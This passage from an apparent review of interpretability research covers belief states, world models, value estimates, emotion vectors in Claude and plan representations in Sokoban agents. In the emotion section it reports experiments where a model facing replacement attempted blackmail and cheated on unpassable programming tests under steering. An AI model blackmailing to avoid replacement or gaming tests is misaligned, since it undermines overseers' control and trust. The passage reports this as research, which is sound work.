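These networks also keep information that doesn't help predict the next token. Consider a machine that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). After "01", the random digit must come next. After "10", an observer can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. The next digit has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A network that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit equally well but do worse one step later. Shai and colleagues studied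 a more complicated machine, for which an observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the machine's state. They found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). They could recover the beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

The machines had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For ordinary language, a full belief state would need more numbers than a network has activations, so any representation of it would have to be compressed. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the beliefs or how it computes them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives an account of how attention updates the beliefs.

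In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use such beliefs. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of simulated agents that respond to one another. A single belief about the whole group needs exponentially more dimensions as the group grows, while separate beliefs about each agent need far fewer. For one group of three, separate beliefs need 24 dimensions instead of 728. The networks learned separate beliefs. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's next prediction changed almost exactly as it should. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the network's normal accuracy. This kind of edit did not work as well on some other processes. When the researchers hid one agent's actions from the network, the beliefs became entangled and the networks needed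 more dimensions.

### Whether one edit launches the intended future

Ehrlich and colleagues measured only the effect on the next token, whereas Liu and Chen, in their collision experiment, followed an edited velocity through twelve steps. Liu and Chen first showed their recurrent networks the altered velocity as an ordinary observation, to check that the networks could predict the resulting path. Edits along one or two directions failed, and the smallest edit they tested that worked was along four. After settling on the procedure, they repeated it on three newly trained networks. Two passed, and the third passed on paths with a collision but not on paths without one.

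After a single step, only 2–3% of the edit's influence remained within the four edited directions, and the rest had spread through the other activations, so the edit does not show that the network stores velocity in four numbers. The procedure also usually worked when Liu and Chen changed both components of an object's velocity at once, although they had fitted it only on changes to one component.

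The failed position edits show why controls matter. The network's predictions met the basic accuracy criterion after the intended edit, after a random edit of the same size, and with no edit. The test therefore could not detect an effect specific to the position edit, and the network may still represent position. Liu and Chen also cite Zhang (2026), who found nearly linear representations of the game state in two world models for reinforcement learning and changed the models' predictions by shifting activations along a probe's directions.

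### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The experiments so far concern particular networks, but Richens and colleagues prove more generally that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that its rules do not change. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. The agent may fail, but on every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

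The proof recovers the environment's rules from the agent's choices between alternatives. Suppose action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with unknown probability *p*. A researcher gives the agent a goal with two options:

- press the left button, then try *a* in *s* ten times and reach *s′* at most *k* times;
- press the right button, then try *a* in *s* ten times and reach *s′* more than *k* times.

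The agent can't influence the count, so a perfect agent presses the button for the likelier option. If *p* is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The agent will therefore press right for *k* = 2 and left for *k* = 3, which tells the researcher that *p* is close to 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition model. The error in each probability is at most

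√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models, though rare transitions can remain poorly known. Agents that care only about the immediate next state need no model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from their choices. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked on average for agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

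The theorem concerns what a researcher can infer from the agent's behaviour. It does not show where the model is in the network or that the agent uses it to plan, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge this second limit. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, even though none of its entries represented a transition. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a network stores its model in a form that can guide action. Such experiments have decoded maps from a language-model agent in a grid world and a partial transition model from a Sokoban network.

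In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that do not see the full state. The second extension proves less than the paper's title suggests, because its goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. For the goals in the proof, an agent can perform optimally by choosing the right first action and then acting at random forever, because delay is not penalized. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) analyzes the case where nobody tells the agent its task. The information then has to be in the agent's memory of its experience, which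 brings the theory closer to the lasting internal states that researchers look for in networks.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

A network can predict well without a consistent model of what it predicts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues developed stricter tests for worlds with definite states and fixed rules in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, by which two histories lead to the same state exactly when they permit the same continuations. In Othello, two different orders of moves can produce the same board with the same player to move. If a network allows different continuations after the two orders, it is tracking something other than the board, even if nearly every move it proposes is legal.

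Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to game playing, logic puzzles and navigation. In all three, the networks did well on existing measures, but their world models were much less coherent than those measures suggested. A network with an incoherent world model can fail at a task only slightly different from the one it learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) turns this into another test, in which researchers give a trained model small new tasks whose answers depend only on the supposed state and observe how it generalises from them.

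These findings are compatible with the theorem. A predictor only needs to be right about the sequences it meets in training, whereas Richens and colleagues assume an agent that is competent at many long goals, including unusual ones. The theorem implies that an agent whose behaviour reflects a badly wrong model of the transitions must perform poorly on some of those goals. The Othello edits are also compatible with an imperfect model. They show that a network uses its board representation in the positions tested, but not that the representation stays correct in every game.

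It is hard to test exactly how well a network tracks a situation. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) observes that many tasks mix tracking with perception or planning, which makes failures hard to attribute, while small artificial tasks let large networks memorise answers or find shortcuts. In its benchmark of ten million chess games, a network must reconstruct the exact position from the moves alone, including facts that the board does not show, such as whether a player may still castle.

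### V-JEPA 2, a predictor without a goal

Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 is a hard case for the distinction between a world model and a plan, because it represents future actions but has no part in choosing them. It learned without any reward, by predicting the missing parts of over a million hours of internet video. It makes these predictions in its own representations, so it doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that it represents other people's future actions: on videos of kitchen work, its recall of the next action was 39.7% when allowed five guesses.

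*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how researchers froze this network and trained a second one on top of it to control a robot arm. The second network predicts the representation of the next video frame from earlier frames and an action. It needed less than 62 hours of robot video, without labels, rewards or training on the particular tasks. An outside program uses the predictions to choose actions, a method called model predictive control. The program proposes sequences of actions, uses the second network to predict where each would lead, and compares the results with a goal. It then carries out the start of the best sequence, observes what happened and searches again.

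While the loop runs, the network's activations nearly meet the definition of a plan. They represent the effects of actions that the arm has not yet taken, and they influence which actions it takes. But the network makes the same kind of prediction for sequences that the program rejects, and a sequence becomes the plan only when the program selects it by comparing its predicted effects with the goal. If an engineer gives the program a different goal, the arm acts differently even though no weight in either network has changed. The network and the program together have a plan and a goal, and someone watching only the arm could not tell which part supplied them.

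## Estimates of how well things are going

The program that controls V-JEPA 2's robot arm scores each sequence of actions by comparing its predicted result with a goal. An agent trained by reward can learn its own way of evaluating situations, called a value function. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps acting as it does. If a correct turn in the foggy corridor earns a reward of 1, the value is the agent's chance of turning the right way. This value rises or falls with each glimpse of the lamp, before the agent receives any reward.

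Reward scores what has just happened, while value is a forecast of rewards to come. A preference is a tendency to choose one option over another, which an agent can have without estimating the value of either. Unlike a goal, a value of 0.80 doesn't specify any outcome, such as reaching the left-hand room. (Researchers sometimes write down a reward function to describe an agent's goal, which is a separate use of the term.)

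### Learning from a change in prospects

Most algorithms count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (a number slightly below 1) for each step of delay. When an agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′* and receives reward *r*, its prediction error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

Researchers also call this the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Suppose an agent picks up a key, which moves it from a situation *s* with an estimated value of 0.4 to one with an estimated value of 0.9. The reward is 0 and γ is 0.9, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.41. The positive error means things are going better than the agent estimated, although no reward has arrived. The algorithm then adds a fraction of the error to the old estimate. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for *s* rises from 0.4 to about 0.61.

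Over many episodes, this rule passes value backwards from the reward to the events that led to it. In the table, the agent always picks up the key, opens the door and gets a reward of 1 for going through. All estimates start at 0, with the same discount factor and step size.

| Successful episodes | Value at the start | Value when holding the key | Value at the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
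| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Very many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Once holding the key has a high value, picking it up produces a positive error, so the algorithm can reinforce that action before the episode ends. When the estimates are accurate, the errors average to zero. For example, after one red glimpse in the corridor, the next glimpse raises the value from 0.80 to 0.94 with probability 0.68 or lowers it to 0.50 with probability 0.32, and these changes cancel on average.

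### Actor and critic

An actor-critic agent has one output for its policy (the actor) and another for its value estimate (the critic). During training, the critic's prediction error replaces the advantage in the policy update, so an action becomes more probable if it led to a better situation than the critic predicted. After training, the agent needs only the actor, so deleting the critic's output would not change how the agent acts.

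Finding an accurate value estimate in an actor-critic agent does not show that the estimate guides the agent's actions. If the actor and critic are separate networks, editing the critic's activations cannot change what the trained agent does. If they share layers, training the critic also shapes activations that the actor receives, and only an intervention can show whether the actor uses them. Some other agents, such as Q-learning agents, act on their estimates directly. A Q-learning agent estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each available action *a* and normally takes the action with the highest value, so changing an estimate can immediately change the action. Value estimates can also be hard to distinguish from plans. In one Sokoban network, the channels that mark paths also behave somewhat like action values.

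### Learning with frozen weights

An agent can learn from reward even when its weights no longer change. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks until it can learn partly through changes in its activations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network of 48 units on games with two slot machines. In each game, the machines had new, hidden chances of paying out, and the network had 100 pulls to earn as much as it could. Its inputs were the last reward, its last choice and the number of the pull. An actor-critic algorithm adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 games, and the researchers then froze the weights.

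The frozen network still learned which machine paid better in new games. It lost less reward from choosing the worse machine than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results are averages over the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings.

Since the weights were fixed, anything the network learned during a game had to be in its activations, which the researchers reset before the next game. Without the reward among its inputs, the network performed at chance. The activations must therefore carry information about past rewards that guides the network's choices. The test doesn't show what form this information takes. It could be a running value for each machine or a belief about which machine is better.

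The learning procedure a network runs in its activations can differ from the algorithm that trained its weights. In one version of the game, one machine paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. One win on the left machine therefore makes it 90% likely to be the better one, by the same calculation as for the lamp. A network trained on such games can use this link between the machines, while general-purpose algorithms treat them as unrelated.

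Recurrent agents of this kind became perhaps the simplest and most common baseline for later work, according to *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023). But a network may not need training to hold such a history. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) describes agents whose recurrent part kept its initial weights while the other parts learned. The untrained parts retained information over long periods, and the agents performed competitively with far fewer trainable weights. So a probe that finds past rewards in a recurrent state may be detecting information that any such network would keep, and training may mostly add the ability to use it.

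### Reaching goals without rewards

An agent can also learn something like value without reward. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the designers give the agent a target state as input, and its critic learns how likely each action is to lead there. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the target. The closer the two lists are, the higher the critic's score.

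To train the critic, the algorithm takes a state and action from a recorded episode, a later state from the same episode, and several states from other episodes. The critic must pick out the true later state. Suppose the list for the true state is at distance 1 from the list for the state and action, and the lists for two false candidates are at distances 2 and 3. The usual formula gives the true state a probability of e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^−2 + e^−3), or about 0.67. The update raises this probability by moving the true state's list closer to the list for the state and action and moving the false candidates' lists farther away. The critic learns by prediction, much as a language model learns to pick the next word. The actor then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the given target.

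*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to simulated robots. Earlier agents of this type typically had about four layers. Using up to 64 layers improved performance two- to fivefold on robot arm tasks, more than twentyfold in long mazes and more than fiftyfold on some humanoid tasks. Performance often improved in jumps. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over it, and performance kept rising up to 1,024 layers in the critic and 512 in the actor.

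The critics also scored positions differently in a maze where the start was close to the target but behind a wall, so the agent first had to move away from the target. The 4-layer critic gave high scores near the start, as if only straight-line distance mattered. The 64-layer critic gave high scores near the target that tapered off along the route through the maze. The researchers decoded these values but didn't edit the critic's activations while the agent was moving. The critic still shapes behaviour during training, because the actor learns from its scores. Deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor in one arm task, but the reverse was true in one maze.

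Depth did not always help. When Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on the same experience, the deep network did better only if a deep agent had collected that experience. A shallow agent explored too little for either network to learn much. On fixed datasets from an existing benchmark, the 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate. Algorithms that learn from TD errors gained nothing from more than four layers, so the result is stronger evidence about this training method than about value estimates in general.

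### Prediction errors in a language model

Language models can also learn from rewards that appear in their prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a text game. In each round, the model first chose left or right to reach one of two states, which earned nothing, and then chose again to get a reward. It played 30 rounds, the first seven with random moves. The model often found the best strategy, but a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance. A Q-learning algorithm matched the larger model's choices better than a variant of the algorithm that used only immediate reward, which suggests that the model took the second choice into account when making the first.

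The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and compared the features with the prediction errors of the Q-learning algorithm. One feature, about two-fifths of the way through the network, correlated at 0.58 with these errors. Setting it to zero made the model play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not make the model's play less like a Q-learner. When the researchers forced the first feature to a strongly negative value, features that had tracked action values and prediction errors did so less closely.

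In another task, the model had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid. Its predictions of the same moves got worse when the researchers replaced the rewards in the prompt with random ones. They also got worse when the researchers removed four features that correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' prediction errors, while removing control features had little effect. A third task had no rewards, only a sequence of places on a hidden map. The researchers again found features resembling TD errors, in this case errors in predicting which places would come later.

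These experiments show more than decoding could, because removing the features changed behaviour. It is less clear what the features represent. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and a general surprise signal would also respond to unexpected rewards. A stronger test would be to raise or lower the feature after a particular choice and check whether the model then makes that choice more or less often.

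### Expecting a correct answer

When a language model works on a question with a checkable answer, the value of its situation is the probability that it will end up with the right answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for an estimate of this probability after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. They trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, better than the confidence the models expressed in words. When a model answered "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. These results show that the estimate can be decoded and that it correlates with answering "I don't know", but they don't show that it affects what the model does.

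Long reasoning makes the estimate harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures how often a probe ranks a success above a failure, where guessing would score 0.5. For one open model from OpenAI, set to reason at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a non-linear one 0.76. The non-linear probe was worse than the linear one at predicting the exact success rate, so the information may be less accessible and not just in a different form. This makes sense, because a model about to write thousands of words has not yet done most of the reasoning that will decide its answer.

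*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probes for the chance of success at a later point, after the model has started reasoning but before it states an answer. The paper does not claim that the model itself has access to what the probes find. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites work by Roy and colleagues in which probe directions detected signals of hallucination but failed to correct it when used for steering.

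In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tried to identify the units that carry the estimate. They motivate the search with an idealised agent in which the logarithm of an action's probability equals (*Q* − *V*)/τ, where τ controls how randomly the agent acts. A good policy might therefore contain information about value, though they do not present this argument as proof. The equation determines only the difference between *Q* and *V*, so an agent could choose perfectly without representing *V* itself.

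Researchers trained a small non-linear probe to predict success from the activations of one layer, then removed the inputs it weighted least. Accuracy stayed about the same with less than 1% of the units left, and they call these remaining units value neurons. Before the answer began, the probes ranked a success above a failure 67% of the time on average. Question length alone gave the correct ranking 62% of the time, and it was more accurate than the value neurons for the smallest model tested.

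The researchers took a Qwen model that solved 75.2% of a set of mathematical problems and set 1% of the units in one layer to zero. They did this separately for four layers and averaged the results.

| Units removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Units chosen by a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

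Removing the value neurons clearly changes behaviour, but not necessarily because they represent value. Removing them from one layer left the model solving only 1.2% of the problems, which looks more like a breakdown than the loss of an estimate. Xu and colleagues note that the value neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and they describe their causal evidence as preliminary. Removing the value neurons from a single layer hardly affected the recall of facts, which supports their interpretation. But damage that builds up over a long solution would produce the same pattern, because factual answers are short.

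Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to read prediction errors. They called the units it relied on "dopamine neurons", after brain cells with a similar role. To calculate the true errors, they had the model complete its solution several times from the end of each paragraph and measured how much each paragraph changed the success rate. In one example, a unit's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. A search program used the probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when continuations were chosen at random. As with V-JEPA 2, an outside program acted on the estimate, so the result doesn't show that the models use it by themselves.

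### Emotion concepts in Claude

People's sense of how things are going often takes the form of an emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reasoned that a model trained to predict human writing would benefit from these representations, because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages.

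The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each, without using the word or its direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activation of the "afraid" vector rose as the dose increased to dangerous levels. The direction along which the vectors varied most ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, in line with human ratings (*r* = 0.81). Position along this direction is a kind of evaluation, but it isn't a value function because it doesn't estimate future reward.

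To test the link with choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between activities in 4,032 pairings of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (*r* = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (*r* = −0.74). The researchers then added a vector while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against a given rival would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector closely matched its original correlation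 with the scores (*r* = 0.85).

This shows that the vectors can change what the model chooses. However, the steering was strong, using a vector half as large as the typical activations, and the choices were answers to hypothetical questions. Further experiments used vectors at most a tenth as large as the activations and examined the model's actions. One tested whether the model would attempt blackmail. It played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released version often recognised the test and then didn't attempt blackmail.

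| Steering, at 5% of typical activation size | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one such case, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so the effects don't fit a single scale from bad to good. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested four mood-like directions in several models. Steering shifted the tone of replies as intended in 30 of 32 combinations of model and direction, but the test didn't measure what the models chose to do.

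Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that these representations help produce. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise says the results don't show whether language models feel anything. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they don't belong specifically to Claude. They seem to come largely from pretraining, although later training made some, such as "brooding" and "reflective", more active and others, such as "playful", less active.

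The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. They can change from one phrase to the next, so they don't track a lasting mood. The researchers trained another probe to find a character's emotion even when the text didn't express it. It worked on the test dialogues, but on ordinary documents its responses were weak, and the passages it responded to had little emotional content. If the model keeps track of a character's emotion over a long conversation, it may do so by looking up stored activations from earlier tokens when needed.

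## Plans inside game-playing agents

A value estimate measures an agent's prospects but doesn't specify its next moves. A plan does, because it is a sequence of possible future actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for saying that an agent plans:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
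- the plans influence which actions it takes.

Model-based agents, such as the system that controls V-JEPA 2's robot arm, usually meet these requirements by design. A model-free agent that plans must meet all three within the activations of one network. Bush and colleagues require the agent to predict the consequences of its actions in some way, but not to have a separate world model. The most detailed evidence that model-free agents can plan comes from Sokoban.

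### An agent that benefits from waiting

A Sokoban player walks a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The consequences of an early move may therefore appear only dozens of moves later. On boards of arbitrary size, the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

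Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. Its internal state consists of channels, which are grids with one activation for each square of the board. The network updates them with kernels, small tables of weights that combine the activations of a square and its neighbours in the same way everywhere on the board. The standard version has three layers of 32 channels each. Before every move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

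The DRC agent learned through an actor-critic algorithm. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, with a penalty of 1 for taking a box off a target and a small penalty for each step. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of test levels. A ResNet, an image network without recurrence, solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. With seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the DRC agent's performance fell by only 3.5%.

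Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to handle unfamiliar layouts, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. To test the effect of extra time, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agent observed nothing new while it waited, but its network kept running. On levels of medium difficulty, its performance improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

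In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), another group trained a similar agent and tracked this effect during training. The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent had learned to solve more of those without waiting.

We would expect these results from a planner, but other explanations are possible. The kernels carry most information only a short distance at each update, so waiting also gives the agent more time to gather information from distant parts of the board. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that reproduces a planner's behaviour almost perfectly by other means. Their own definition would include such a network. Bush and colleagues set stricter requirements, and testing them requires examining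 the agent's activations.

### Reading and redirecting a route

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent of their own. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends mainly on the squares next to it, so they expected the agent to represent its plan square by square. They looked for two concepts:

- the side from which the agent will next enter the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

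Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after watching the rest of the episode.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each square's label from one layer's 32 activations at that square. Most squares have the label "never", and a probe that always guessed it would often be right, so they used a score that weights all five labels equally. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. The probes on the agent's activations did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to the agent's probes, which suggests that the agent stores each label at the square it describes.

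When the decoded labels were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately. Bush and colleagues interpret this as an improving plan. However, the probes' score measures how closely the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it.

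The researchers also watched plans form on individual levels. Arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In one example, the arrows first traced an obvious but impossible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the agent reassigned boxes to different targets. The researchers have only these qualitative examples as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The examples show that plans improve, but not whether the agent predicted that the first plan would fail.

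The evidence that plans influence actions is stronger. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They tried to make the agent take the long route by adding the probes' vectors to its activations. They added the vector for "never" on the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction that led along it. In 200 levels, the routes were for the agent to reach the boxes, and in another 200, they were for pushing a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

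| Layer edited | Agent's detour, probe vectors | Agent's detour, random vectors | Box's detour, probe vectors | Box's detour, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the probes' vectors. Their success varied greatly from one set to the next, perhaps because some happened to disturb the short route, leaving only the long one. But the probes' vectors did much better in every layer. In the examples that the researchers decoded after an edit, the agent's whole plan had changed to follow the long route, not just its next move. However, the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how long an altered plan would last by itself.

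Plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the two concepts and how many more medium levels the agent solved after waiting. The two measures were strongly correlated, and waiting reliably helped the agent only once the concepts were well formed. Many other abilities also improve during this period, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the detours.

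### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure that produces these plans. They studied the network from the 2024 study, trained for two billion steps. It receives a 10 × 10 image with one coloured pixel per square, whereas Bush and colleagues' agent received an 8 × 8 board with seven numbers per square. The outer ring of the larger board is always wall, so both agents move in an area of the same size. But the two networks were trained separately and on different inputs, so their details may differ.

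Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels one by one instead of training probes. They classified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will go right. Other path channels represent the agent's own route or combine several directions. Of the remaining 37, some mark targets and other objects, some hold the next move, and 21 had no clear meaning.

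The network builds a path in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the image activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** A forward kernel continues a path from a box. If a box will go right from one square, the kernel also activates "right" on the next square to the right. A backward kernel works from the target and activates the square from which a push to the right would bring the box there. Other kernels make paths turn, but they have smaller weights, so paths go straight where they can.
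3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The kernels that extend paths also pass these along, so a path that runs into a wall fades from that end.
4. **Competing.** If channels for two directions are active at the same square, each reduces the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, two equally good paths stayed active together.

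The agent has to stand behind a box to push it, so the channels that represent its own route copy the box's path one square over and add a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square and copy it to every square of the grid, where the output layers read it.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20 × 20 level where the first attempt fails. The network extends one path from the box and another backward from the target. The second path soon reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn. The kernel for straight paths is stronger, so the path continues up until it meets a wall, then turns sideways and hits another wall. This produces a strong negative activation, which travels back along the path to the junction and weakens the upward path there. The alternative that the upward path had suppressed then becomes active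 and meets the path from the box, completing a route for the agent. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall.

They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for more distant moves, but only 48.9% of the time in the channels for moves in the near future. The lower figure is partly because negative activations in those channels also come from competition between directions. These results measure plan revision, which the earlier examples did not, but they cover only one kind of evaluation, the rejection of routes that obstacles block.

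### What the path channels do

To test whether the agent relies on plans it has already made, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the information that selected channels had carried over from earlier computation. The network could still recompute these channels from the current image. Removing this information from the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Removing it from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. The result also shows something the detour experiment left open, that the agent depends on information that lasts from one moment to the next.

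The researchers then compared edits to the channels with edits along the directions of linear probes. They measured how often an edit could change the agent's next move at 10,000 moments from play.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that copy the next move across the grid | 99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
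| Probe for the agent | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight the probes give to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the move. The probe in the corridor example had the same weakness. The agent's path channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included many moments when it was pushing one. In the agent detours of Bush and colleagues, the agent had yet to reach the boxes, which may be why those edits worked so well.

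Some path channels are short-term and represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others are long-term and represent moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan two uses of the same square. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down from it, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is made. The second move then passes to a short-term channel.

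Path activations also resemble the action values of a Q-learning agent. Targets contribute positive activations, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the agent chooses the direction with the highest activation. But each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so true action values would be lower for longer paths, while path activations don't decrease with path length. The agent normally takes the shorter path because that path is complete sooner.

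Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by starting the network with two unfinished paths to the same target, 13 and 7 squares long. When each path was missing two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter one. In this level, the network's choice depended on how soon a path connected and how strong that path's activations were, not on how much reward the path would bring.

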